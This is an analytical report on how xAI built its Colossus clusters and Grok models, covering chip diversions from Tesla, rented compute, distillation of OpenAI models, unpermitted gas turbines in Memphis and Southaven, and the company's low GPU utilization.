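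Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, with compute replacing labour well in the first version and badly in the second. The 0.89 doesn't fit that description, because a value below 1 means that compute and labour are complements rather than substitutes. The margins of error for both the 0.89 and the 1.49 include 1. The finding that raw compute replaces researchers easily therefore depends a good deal on how they price the compute and which years they include.

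The estimates for near-frontier experiments are more consistent, but the method may be part of the reason. Whitfill and Wu controlled for training compute, although they had already assumed that research compute was a fixed share of it. The same quantity is therefore on both sides of the equation, and the number of experiments a laboratory can run never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

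The assumption that laboratories choose the cheapest mix is also doubtful. Nvidia has at times had more orders than chips, so a laboratory's compute per employee may reflect what it could get rather than what it wanted. The correction using local wages deals with a different problem, the possibility that companies using a lot of compute also push up researchers' pay.

If the estimates for raw compute are right, a newcomer can make up for a small staff by running many more experiments, but if those for near-frontier experiments are right, extra chips will help little without more researchers to use them. Which estimates are right may depend on how well small experiments predict what happens in a full-sized model. A laboratory that can trust small tests gets many more useful experiments out of the same chips, and researchers probably learn from experience when to trust them.

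Other models of AI research don't resolve the disagreement. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of 1 for its main results, then tests other values. It notes that if scientists are harder to replace than this, the best plan may involve spending more on them. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also fixes the elasticity at 1. It measures labour by the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research and deliberately leaves out how they are organized. Whitfill and Wu also treat all staff as equally productive, so a recruit in the first week counts as much as someone who has worked with the same colleagues for ten years.

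## The case that xAI drew on organizations that already existed

xAI was a new company in March 2023, but Musk had been in the business for years. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sat on its board until 2018. When he founded xAI he was also running SpaceX, the social network X, and Tesla, which trains its self-driving software on Nvidia chips.

Even if organizations take years to grow, xAI could have moved quickly by using ones that already existed. On this view, its record would be weak evidence about what a rich person could do with money alone.

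Much of the evidence comes from people with a complaint against Musk. Some Tesla shareholders sued him in June 2024 for starting a competing AI company. Two months later Elizabeth Warren, a US senator, raised similar concerns in a letter to the chair of Tesla's board. They worried that Tesla was paying for xAI's success, but that wouldn't prove that xAI needed Tesla. A better test is whether another billionaire could have bought whatever xAI got from Tesla on the open market. If so, Tesla's help was only another way of spending capital.

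### Chips and batteries from Tesla

In December 2023, Nvidia staff noted in an internal memo that Musk was sending X 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*, Tesla would in exchange get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June. X therefore got its chips one to six months early, and Tesla waited months for processors worth more than $500 million.

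Musk confirmed the diversion in June 2024, after CNBC reported on the memo. Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reports his explanation that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on. Warren (2024) thought this contradicted his April statement that Tesla would go from 35,000 working Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. But Tesla could have lacked a building for the chips in December and still wanted them a year later.

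Another billionaire who ordered H100s in 2023 could not have got them this early without a second company already in Nvidia's queue. Warren mentions buyers who faced years-long waits. Still, 12,000 chips is only about an eighth of what Colossus 1 started with. The memo, written months before the Memphis project became public, describes a cluster at X, so these chips may never have gone to Memphis.

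Tesla also supplied Megapacks, large batteries designed for electricity grids, which provide backup power at Colossus and steady the supply when demand peaks. SpaceX reports that xAI bought $191 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. Quartz (2026) describes the 2024 and 2025 sums as Megapack sales, and a passage from the filing quoted by Electrek attributes $269 million of the 2026 sum to Megapacks bought in April.

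These purchases came to only 3–4% of AI capital spending in 2024 and 2025, and Tesla sells the same batteries to other customers. Musk may have got xAI a better price or earlier delivery. SpaceX says its own agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as outsiders could get, but it does not say the same of xAI's.

### People who already worked for Musk

According to OpenAI, Musk left its board in 2018 intending to build a rival inside Tesla. Five years later he chose a separate start-up, explaining that some of the best AI engineers would join a start-up but not a relatively established company like Tesla, so an existing organization was a handicap in recruiting them.

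Warren refers to several Tesla employees who moved to xAI. The best known is Ethan Knight, a machine learning scientist who, according to Musk, had been planning to join OpenAI. The shareholders claimed that Musk treated Tesla's and xAI's engineers as a single workforce. When training began in Memphis on 22 July 2024, Musk congratulated the X, xAI and Nvidia teams in a post reproduced by Windows Central (2024). X ran its own data centres, so its staff probably helped set up the machines, although the post doesn't describe their work.

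Musk's contacts among AI researchers also predate xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the opposing lawyer pointed out that Musk had helped Tesla recruit the scientist Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI. The lawyer suggested that Musk was trying to hire OpenAI's top researchers for his other companies in 2017, while he was still on its board.

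Later, xAI also drew on SpaceX and Tesla for management. Staff from both companies audited xAI in March 2026, shortly after SpaceX took it over. In April Michael Nicolls, a vice president at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president.

A billionaire can hire engineers and managers more easily than he can hire people who already know how he works and whom he can move between companies without a negotiation. Managers on loan from a sister company already have some of the shared experience that Penrose thought a growing firm needs. Buying a whole company for its staff is the closest substitute, but it costs far more than hiring them and takes longer than a transfer.

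### X's posts and users

X gave Grok a supply of fresh text and a ready audience. At first, xAI offered Grok only to X's paying subscribers. SpaceX now counts about 550 million monthly users of AI features across Grok and X, but this figure doesn't show how many people use Grok.

The number of paying subscribers is more informative. At the end of March 2026, 4.4 million people paid for one of X's packages and 1.9 million for one of Grok's own. Most subscribers therefore came through X, though many of them may pay for reasons unrelated to Grok. Grok's own subscriptions had doubled from 0.9 million in three months, but the later count includes the SuperGrok Lite package and the earlier one doesn't.

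Tesla may have had useful data too. Warren cites press reports that some of xAI's investors expected Tesla's data to give xAI an advantage. The shareholders alleged that Musk had taken this data for xAI, or meant to, without paying Tesla properly. They alleged this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Footage from cars would probably do little for a chatbot anyway.

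Musk bought X on the open market for $44 billion in late 2022. Another billionaire could do the same if a large social network came up for sale, which doesn't happen often. Licensing text and advertising the chatbot would be cheaper, but wouldn't put the chatbot in front of hundreds of millions of existing users.

### Computing rented before Colossus

xAI trained its early models on other companies' machines. Mobile World Live traces Oracle's public link with xAI back to an earnings call in September 2023. By July 2024, as Data Center Dynamics reported, xAI was one of the largest customers of Oracle's cloud service. It also used Amazon's cloud and spare room in X's data centres.

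Sources differ on how many GPUs xAI rented from Oracle. The Information, a technology news site, reported around 16,000. Musk replied that xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s and had trained Grok-2 on them, while Fortune (2024) wrote that the model was trained on about 15,000. All three could be right if Oracle had delivered only part of the order and the training run used most of the GPUs that had arrived. Even the largest figure is less than a quarter of the number of GPUs in Colossus 1.

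xAI and Oracle had also discussed a deal worth $10 billion over several years. The talks ended in July 2024 because Oracle couldn't meet Musk's timetable and worried that his preferred site didn't have enough power. *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 bln server deal* cites a source who told Reuters that another customer had taken the capacity under discussion. Anyone with the money could therefore have rented on this scale.

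Speed was harder to buy. Musk said xAI built the Memphis cluster itself because it had to be faster than any other AI company, and that this was "the only way to catch up". If Oracle, with its long experience of data centres, couldn't offer the schedule that xAI then met, some of xAI's speed must have come from something Oracle didn't sell. It may have come from Musk's own managers, or from the Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro staff who worked on site. Electricity was also part of Oracle's difficulty. xAI got around that by renting gas turbines, which other buyers can also do.

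### Credit from SpaceX and its investors

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, too late for its cash to have paid for Colossus 1. Axios reports that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025. That is less than the AI segment's operating loss, so the rest of the business appears to have offset some of the segment's loss. But the accounts combine the two companies retrospectively, and they were still separate in 2025.

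SpaceX also brought its creditworthiness. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board. They will pay Valor about $20.2 billion over three leases, with the payments guaranteed by SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries. They paid $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026.

Fortune (2026) reports that an xAI subsidiary sold GPUs to Valor and leased them back, which would have kept the financing off the balance sheet. The auditor, PwC, concluded that the subsidiary had never given up control of the chips, which made Valor in effect a lender holding them as collateral. About $9 billion was therefore recorded as debt.

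Other buyers can also borrow against chips, though those without a large company to guarantee the payments would probably pay more. Valor had invested in SpaceX for years, and a new buyer might not find a lender with that much confidence in its owner. But the help xAI got from both companies was financial, so it fits the case for capital at least as well.

### Answers from OpenAI's models

A newcomer can also learn from a rival's stronger model through distillation. Its engineers send that model many questions and train their own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the abilities that the rival's data, grading programs and tuning produced, without the newcomer having to rebuild any of these.

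Asked at the OpenAI trial on 30 April 2026 whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally distill one another, and then that xAI had "partly" done so. TechRound relays these answers from the New York Times, along with a Reuters report that he called it standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Checking a model's answers against a rival's takes much less from the rival than distillation, which means training on the rival's answers. The reported testimony doesn't establish how much of each xAI did, or for which versions of Grok.

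Two years earlier, Musk had blamed part of Grok-2's delay, from May to August 2024, on removing other models' output from the training data, according to The Decoder (2024). This is compatible with his testimony, because developers often want to remove stray chatbot text from the web, which they didn't choose and whose quality they can't control, even if they also train on answers they collected deliberately. xAI could also have changed its approach.

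Anyone can pay for access to OpenAI's models, so another billionaire could have distilled them as xAI did. The obstacles are contracts and changing attitudes. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes distillation as common but less and less accepted, and notes that the US government has accused China of industrial espionage over it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, by then part of SpaceX, and cited contract violations by Musk's companies.

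Distillation supports the idea that xAI's depth came from elsewhere, but the source was a competitor that Musk had left years before, and a small start-up could have afforded it. Distillation also helps more with getting close to the leading models than with overtaking them, because a model trained on a rival's answers doesn't usually end up much better than the rival.

### How much the borrowing explains

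The transfers that outsiders can measure are small compared with xAI's own spending. The rest of the argument depends on things that are hard to trace, such as managers' experience, suppliers' trust and Musk's reputation with investors. Huang's praise for Musk's speed in Memphis supports this part of the argument, but Musk was a large customer of Huang's company.

Another problem is that most people who can spend tens of billions of dollars also own companies with managers, suppliers and engineers, apart from some state funds and founders who have sold their businesses. DeepSeek, for example, had a hedge fund behind it. So the kind of work a buyer's existing companies do is probably what matters. Tesla had about 35,000 H100s running by April 2024, more than xAI was renting, and a fortune made in property or retail wouldn't come with anything comparable.

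Help from existing organizations may also explain xAI's construction work better than its research. Tesla and SpaceX knew how to build factories, buy equipment in bulk and arrange power. But neither they nor X had made a frontier language model, so xAI had to get that knowledge by hiring researchers or learning from rivals' models. Tesla's experience of running large clusters probably helped the research somewhat, since chips fail in much the same way whatever model they are training.

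In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as he had done with Tesla. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, its project for an AI agent that could do any office job, after the project's leader left. Three years of access to Musk's other companies had evidently not produced a research organization that satisfied him. But Musk had just put xAI under SpaceX, and it suited him to blame the old structure.

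Borrowing also caused problems. Tesla got its chips late, its shareholders sued, and Warren raised the possibility that the securities regulator would act. A billionaire who owned all his companies outright could move chips and staff between them more easily, but he would have no public shareholders to help pay for either.

### Where the three views part

A quick first model fits all three views. They disagree about four other things:

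| Disputed point | If money is enough | If depth takes years to grow | If xAI borrowed its depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast money buys hardware | Any buyer who pays enough can match xAI's speed | Machines may arrive quickly, but a new team needs longer to make them work together | Only buyers with supplier ties and experienced builders can match it |
| Whether hardware turns into leading models | Models improve roughly in line with compute, so xAI should catch up | xAI gets less out of each chip and trails for several generations | xAI does better at building clusters than at research |
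| Whether hired people stay and perform | High pay attracts good researchers, and their know-how comes with them | Recruits need years together, and many leave before then | Staff from Musk's other companies can fill gaps in management but not in research |
| Whether other buyers fared alike | Buyers who spent similar sums got similar results | Most newcomers fell short, whatever they spent | Buyers with suitable companies did well, and those with only money did badly |

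## How Colossus was built in 122 days

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online in Memphis in 122 days from start to finish. Money accounts for part of that speed. The rest came from an empty factory, Nvidia's engineers and gas turbines that xAI ran without permits. The next buyer might not be able to get these.

### An empty factory instead of a new building

At the launch of Grok-3 in February 2025, Musk said xAI had first received quotes of 18 to 24 months to build a data centre, which made losing "a certainty". He therefore looked for an existing building, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*. *Our gigafactory*, a page on xAI's website, gives the quote as 24 months.

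Musk seems to have planned a slower schedule not long before. According to Quartz, The Information saw a May 2024 presentation in which he told investors that he wanted the supercomputer running by the next fall (probably fall 2025), possibly with Oracle as a partner.

xAI reportedly considered eight sites around the country, as Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* recounts. It chose a former Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis with 785,000 square feet of floor, or about 13 football fields. The building came with a cooling tower, heavy electrical feeds and full air conditioning, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computers, adds that a 16-inch gas main supplied the site and that a 1.1-gigawatt gas power station stands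 across the street.

Much of the gap between the quotes and the 122 days comes from the existing factory. The two-year estimate was for a data centre built from scratch, but xAI's site already had a shell, a cooling tower and power lines. Money made little difference here, since rent on an old factory is small next to the price of 100,000 GPUs. Any company could have rented the site, but few empty factories have a gas main that size, so a second company in a hurry would probably have had to settle for a worse one.

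xAI may have saved time by paying its full property tax, which was expensive but left it with one less deal to negotiate. Companies that move to Memphis often negotiate cuts of as much as 75%, but the city's mayor says xAI did not ask for one.

### What the 122 days cover

Sources variously date the choice of site to March or June 2024, and the start of operation to July, September or December. Most of these dates are correct, but they refer to different events.

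Phoenix Investors, a property firm, bought the factory in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024, according to *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025). Government Technology's *What city will be home to the supercomputer behind Elon Musk's xAI?* reports that talks with city officials began in March. Hetzner dates the choice of site to June, probably because the Memphis chamber of commerce announced the project on 5 June.

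In his September post, Musk indicated that the 122 days ended that weekend, which puts the start around 3 May. According to NVIDIA (2024), training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. If that was the training Musk announced on 22 July, the first racks arrived around 3 July.

| Date | Event | Days since 3 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | xAI leases the factory | – |
| 3 May | The count of 122 days begins | 0 |
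| Early June | xAI moves in, and the chamber announces the project | about 33 |
| 3 July | The first racks arrive | 61 |
| 22 July | Musk announces that training has started | 80 |
| 2 September | Musk announces that 100,000 GPUs are online | 122 |
| 1 May 2025 | The site gets its full 150-megawatt grid supply | 363 |

If the count began in May, half of the 122 days went into preparing the building before any rack arrived. The count could also have run from 22 March to 22 July, which is exactly 122 days. Those dates would fit the lease and SpaceX's prospectus, in which the 122 days end when the first part of the cluster comes online. Musk's post makes the May start more likely.

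Either way, the count leaves out the search for a site, the permanent power supply, and at least some of the wait for chips, which xAI must have ordered earlier. Measured from the lease to the full 100,000 GPUs, the project took five or six months, which is still very fast.

The December date has two likely origins. In July 2024 SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had about 32,000 GPUs in Memphis and expected the rest by the fourth quarter (Data Center Dynamics, 2024). xAI also says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days, and 92 days after 2 September is 3 December.

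### Racks, cooling and network

The server makers Dell and Supermicro each supplied about half of the racks. The most detailed public description, ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (2024), covers only Supermicro's racks. It discloses that Supermicro sponsored it, that Musk's team had to approve the tour, and that some details stayed hidden.

Each Supermicro rack holds eight servers with eight H100s each, or 64 GPUs. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs with its own networking, and the builders repeated this group across four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. The cluster needed about 1,560 racks. Identical groups should be quicker to install because crews repeat the same job, and one hall can start running while another is still empty.

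At 700 watts per chip, the GPUs in one rack can draw about 45 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Fans can't easily remove that much heat from such a small space, so Supermicro's racks pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. Heat exchangers in the rear doors remove the remaining heat. Quick-release couplings let a technician disconnect a server with one hand.

Supermicro had shown a prototype of these servers in late 2023, so xAI didn't have to wait for a design. This step was fast because of Supermicro's skill, which any customer could buy.

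Nvidia provided the network as well as the GPUs. Clusters like this use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through its main processor. Builders had usually used InfiniBand, a specialized network, for this. xAI instead used Spectrum-X, Nvidia's adaptation of Ethernet, the standard that most office networks use.

Ordinary Ethernet can send several large streams of data down the same link while other links sit idle. Spectrum-X detects such collisions and reroutes data. NVIDIA, which sells Spectrum-X, says in a press release that Colossus kept 95% of its data throughput while training a Grok model, against 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. These figures measure network performance rather than MFU.

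The four halls may not have worked as one machine from the start. Musk described a single RDMA network linking all 100,000 GPUs, but Lockwood mentions rumours that the halls were not designed to run as a single system. Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, but they wrote that a year later.

The 19 days from first rack to first training are the most impressive part of the schedule. Data Center Dynamics doubted that training had really begun on 22 July, because debugging and tuning take time. The pace of delivery is at least plausible. The 32,000 GPUs in SemiAnalysis's account would fill 500 racks, or about 26 racks a day over 19 days. Installing the other 68,000 GPUs by 2 September would have required about 25 racks a day. Both rates depend on Dell's racks holding as many GPUs as Supermicro's, and SemiAnalysis itself expected the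 work to take longer.

Machines can't begin training within 19 days of arriving unless the power, pipes and cables are ready for them and the training software already works. xAI had software for the same chips because it had been training on H100s rented from Oracle. This experience was organizational depth, though xAI had only about a year of it.

Nvidia says that it and xAI built Colossus, and Lockwood finds it unclear what Dell and Supermicro contributed beyond their products. Another buyer could order the same racks and switches but might not get as much of Nvidia's attention, because Colossus was also a showcase for Nvidia's Ethernet products.

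### Power from turbines, batteries and the grid

The factory's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts in July 2024. The chips alone could draw 70 megawatts, and the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), expected the whole site to need 150. Data centres of this size typically wait years for a grid connection while the utility checks that supplying them won't harm other customers.

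xAI avoided the wait by bringing in portable gas turbines. The first appeared in June, and at least 18 stood next to the factory by September. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, estimated that they could power 50,000 homes. MLGW equated 150 megawatts with 100,000 homes, so the turbines could probably supply around 75 megawatts.

By then, MLGW had approved 50 megawatts from the grid, the most the existing substation could deliver. If xAI was using both the grid and its turbines, it had roughly 125 megawatts. The estimate for the turbines is rough, but xAI may not have been able to run all 100,000 GPUs at full load when Musk made his announcement.

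Training also makes power demand fluctuate, because thousands of GPUs calculate at once and then pause to exchange results. Musk told Lex Fridman in August 2024 that the swings were 10 or 20 megawatts and that "the electrical system freaks out about that". One of the turbines had a capacity of 16 megawatts, so a single swing could equal its entire output. xAI put Tesla's Megapack batteries between the power supply and the computers, where they can charge when demand drops and discharge when it rises.

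Money solved both problems quickly, but it helped much less with the grid connection. Requests above 50 megawatts needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies MLGW. In January 2025, four months after Colossus went online, xAI was still waiting for its first 150 megawatts. It had paid for a new substation, but the law required MLGW to study each request, and a second request for 150 megawatts was still under review. Doug McGowen, who runs MLGW, called it "a physics problem, not a political problem" (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*).

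The new substation began delivering 150 megawatts on 1 May 2025, eight months after Musk's announcement and about 14 months after the lease. By then xAI had also installed Megapacks that could supply another 150 megawatts during outages or demand peaks. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates the first phase's full operational capability to this day. The chamber promotes local business and had reason to present the project favorably, but by its definition the first phase took nearly three times as long as 122 days.

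xAI put off work that it didn't need in order to start. Colossus was expected to use up to a million gallons of water a day, and in February 2025 the city council agreed to sell xAI 13 acres for an $80 million plant that would recycle wastewater for cooling. Construction later stopped with the plant only partly finished. According to a local water group, completing it would cost another $100 million. McGowen told the council that he had learned of the pause at the same time as everyone else, and that xAI had an entirely new engineering team. The city had no binding agreement to enforce, and SpaceX's AI business now talks of restarting early in 2027.

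### The dispute over turbine permits

The turbines saved more time than anything except the factory, and they carried the most legal risk. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution. xAI ran its turbines without permits in 2024, and the Shelby County Health Department said it had no authority over portable generators unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. The county referred reporters to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which said only that it was looking into the matter.

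The neighbourhoods near the factory already had high asthma rates and poor air. Residents objected to the extra pollution and to learning of the project only when the chamber announced it. The law center estimated that the gas turbines in Memphis could emit 130 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

xAI applied in early 2025 for a permit for 15 permanent turbines, while running more than twice as many. After the law center threatened to sue, the county approved the 15. The dozens of temporary machines left Memphis around the time that similar ones appeared across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was building a power plant for Colossus 2. An xAI manager described the plan there as copy and paste.

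Mississippi's environmental regulator let each portable turbine run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that dozens of turbines operating together are in effect one stationary power plant, which needs a permit even if each turbine is portable. It later asked for an injunction, estimating that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The EPA had said in January that temporary turbines above the federal emission limits may need permits, which strengthens the NAACP's case.

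Residents also sued over noise, alleging lost sleep and falling house prices. One of them, Taylor Logsdon, set up air monitors and found fine particles above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, though the monitors can't show how much came from the turbines. More than 300 people attended a hearing on the permit for 41 permanent turbines, and every speaker opposed it. The regulator granted the permit anyway, and environmental groups are now challenging it.

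The company didn't reply to Michigan Public in 2024 or to Scientific American in 2026, so others have made most of its case in public. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, accepts that the turbines don't have permits but says they are legal because state rules allow them to run for a year without permits. The US Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the NAACP's suit, arguing that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. Tate Reeves, the state's governor, warned of harm to the economy.

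The court turned down the Justice Department, and the company failed to get the suit dismissed, according to the Russian trade report *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews, 2026). The case is undecided.

Regulators have been flexible over the one-year limit. On 30 July 2026, just before the first turbines reached it, a Mississippi commission agreed that 13 of them could run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The agreement also let the newest turbines stay until July 2027. The regulator has been stricter about construction, and is seeking about $6.1 million in fines for work that began at three sites before they had stormwater permits. SpaceX says it is cooperating.

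In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent more than $6.1 million an hour on AI capital projects. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million in annual revenue per megawatt. A 150-megawatt site that avoids an eight-month wait for grid power would therefore gain $1 billion or more in revenue. xAI didn't earn that money because it was using Colossus 1 for its own models at the time, but the figure shows why a company might risk a fine.

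An injunction would cost far more, since it could shut down much of Colossus 2. A rich buyer can reduce this risk somewhat, because a state hesitates to stop an investment of more than $20 billion. George Payne, another Southaven alderman, said it was hard for any community to turn that down. A newcomer would have more trouble getting the Justice Department's help. A Pentagon official supported the department by telling the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could serve national security, so part of xAI's protection came from having already built such a model.

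Building so quickly also burdened people who had no say in it. Daniel Cohan, an engineer at Rice University, points out that portable turbines waste heat that larger power plants use to generate more electricity. The turbines therefore burn more gas for the same output, and neighbours are exposed to the exhaust and noise.

### The second 100,000 GPUs and Colossus 2

xAI's claim to have doubled Colossus in 92 days is hard to date. Counted from 2 September, it would put the doubling in early December 2024, but Mathews still gave the site 100,000 GPUs in January. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, records 200,000 from 17 February 2025, the day Musk launched Grok-3. xAI may have counted from the start of installation, or it may have finished weeks before outsiders knew.

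The second half of the cluster should have been easier to build because the building, suppliers and crews were already in place, but getting power was still the slow part. When the first substation opened in May 2025, about half of the running turbines stayed on to supply the second half until another substation was ready, which the chamber expected that autumn. By September 2025, Colossus 1 needed about 300 megawatts.

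For Colossus 2, xAI used the same methods on a larger scale. In March 2025 it bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and 100 adjacent acres for almost $80 million. It then acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, put rented turbines there and ran power lines to the warehouse. By September, seven 35-megawatt turbines were working, for a total of 245 megawatts. xAI also formed a joint venture with the turbine company Solaris to own 900 megawatts of turbines.

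In May 2025 Musk told CNBC that the new site, Colossus 2, would reach a gigawatt in six to nine months (Newsio, 2025). He also named chips, transformers and power generation as the main limits on AI. Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, but satellite pictures suggested that its cooling could handle only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 946 megawatts that November, excluding cooling and other overheads. Its total power had therefore probably passed a gigawatt by then, at most 20 months after xAI bought the warehouse but later than Musk had said.

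Colossus 2 is now a group of sites, and Musk expects it to hold about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, by the end of 2026. Three of the sites are due to hold a combined 770,000, and two more in Southaven, which Musk plans to open in November and December, are due to hold another 420,000. One of the Southaven sites is a former training ground for police and firefighters, where xAI is putting up two single-storey buildings, and the other is a warehouse that used to store Spam. The number of GPUs already running is certainly smaller than the planned total.

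### How long other builders take

Epoch AI compares building times using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its dates are approximate because new images and filings appear only occasionally. Among the sites it tracks, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt, including cooling, ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The actual time may be as long as 20 months, which would still be towards the fast end of the range.

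Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, Microsoft's Fayetteville site in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July. Abilene has also been slower than expected. In November 2026 it had about 824 megawatts for computing, not counting cooling.

xAI's clearest advantage is at the start of a project, the only stage that Ontiveros and colleagues compared. They counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025, and cooling units say little about how many GPUs were running. A company that starts with a warehouse will also naturally be ahead of one that starts with a field. The advantage may shrink as a site grows, because a gigawatt needs far more power equipment, and every builder waits for the same few manufacturers.

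Other developers have adopted the turbine method. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* finds that at least three of the project's seven US sites will use their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which probably saves time and raises the cost.

Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre for less than ten months. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s three weeks before Colossus 1 reached 100,000. In June 2025 the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic passed Colossus 1 with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. New Carlisle was the largest again in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing, compared with 946 at Colossus 2.

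## How much xAI got out of its hardware

xAI owned the largest AI cluster in the world for several months after September 2024, and has owned one of the largest ever since. If models improve roughly in line with compute, Grok should have led the field at some point. It has come close at least twice. It is harder to tell whether poor use of the chips held it back, because most of what outsiders know about that comes from one leaked memo.

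### Why a large cluster wastes capacity

MFU tends to fall as a cluster grows, partly because hardware breaks. If each GPU fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 has a failure about every 26 minutes. A job that uses the whole cluster would lose more than a quarter of its time if engineers needed ten minutes after each failure to swap in a spare server, reload the last saved copy of the model and redo the lost work.

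GPUs also sit idle while they wait for slower ones. According to Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization*, coordinating a few thousand GPUs is manageable, but idle periods add up quickly across several hundred thousand. Slow memory and slow links between servers make this worse, because the chips can calculate faster than the data arrives.

Reinforcement learning lowers MFU even when nothing goes wrong. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, but it does only about two operations with each parameter. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second but can read only about 1.7 trillion parameters a second, if each takes up two bytes. Writing one answer at a time therefore uses about 0.3% of the GPU's maximum computing speed. Writing 64 answers at once lets the GPU use each parameter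 64 times per read, which raises the figure to about 21%. Time spent grading the answers lowers it again.

The most common explanation for xAI's inefficiency is that it mixed chip generations. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relies on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which counted about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s in Colossus 1. xAI had installed whatever chips it could get. When a job runs on all three types, the fast chips finish each step early and sit idle until the slow ones finish.

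But this can't explain much. The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed and differ mainly in memory, so only the GB200s, about 9% of the chips, would have to wait. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If all of them slowed to the H100's pace, Colossus 1 would lose about 12% of its total capacity, which would lower an MFU of 40% to 35%. xAI could also avoid the loss by running separate jobs on each generation of chip.

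### The 11% memo

In the spring of 2026, Business Insider and then The Information reported on an internal xAI memo. Someone who had seen it told The Information that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks. The company had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, puts the number at 550,000 and says xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, wrote the memo and called the MFU "embarrassingly low".

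Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives xAI's target for GPU utilization as 50%, with no date, and puts Meta at 43% and Google at 46%. The comparison is rough because the Meta and Google figures may cover only large pretraining runs. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. The 11% figure was also surprising because xAI had a reputation for setting up its GPUs the way Nvidia recommends.

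At 11% utilization, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful arithmetic as about 137,500 would at 40%. If every chip had the H100's maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the fleet would take 21 days to do 10^26 operations, compared with six days at 40%.

The 12,000 H100s that Musk diverted from Tesla were worth a little over $500 million, or about $42,000 each. At that price, the other 362,500 GPUs would cost about $15 billion, which is less than SpaceX spent on AI in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A rich enough owner can therefore pay for low utilization, though the extra chips also need power and buildings.

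The 11% MFU is measured against a maximum that assumes every arithmetic unit on every chip is busy in every clock cycle. No laboratory gets near that maximum, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to conclude that 89% of the computing power was going to waste. Several ordinary losses also multiply. Suppose GPUs have a job 80% of the time, spend 40% of that time calculating instead of waiting, and run at 35% of their top speed while they calculate. MFU is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.35, or about 11%, even though only a fifth of the chips have no job. A laboratory that raises those three figures to 95%, 75% and 56% reaches an MFU of 40%.

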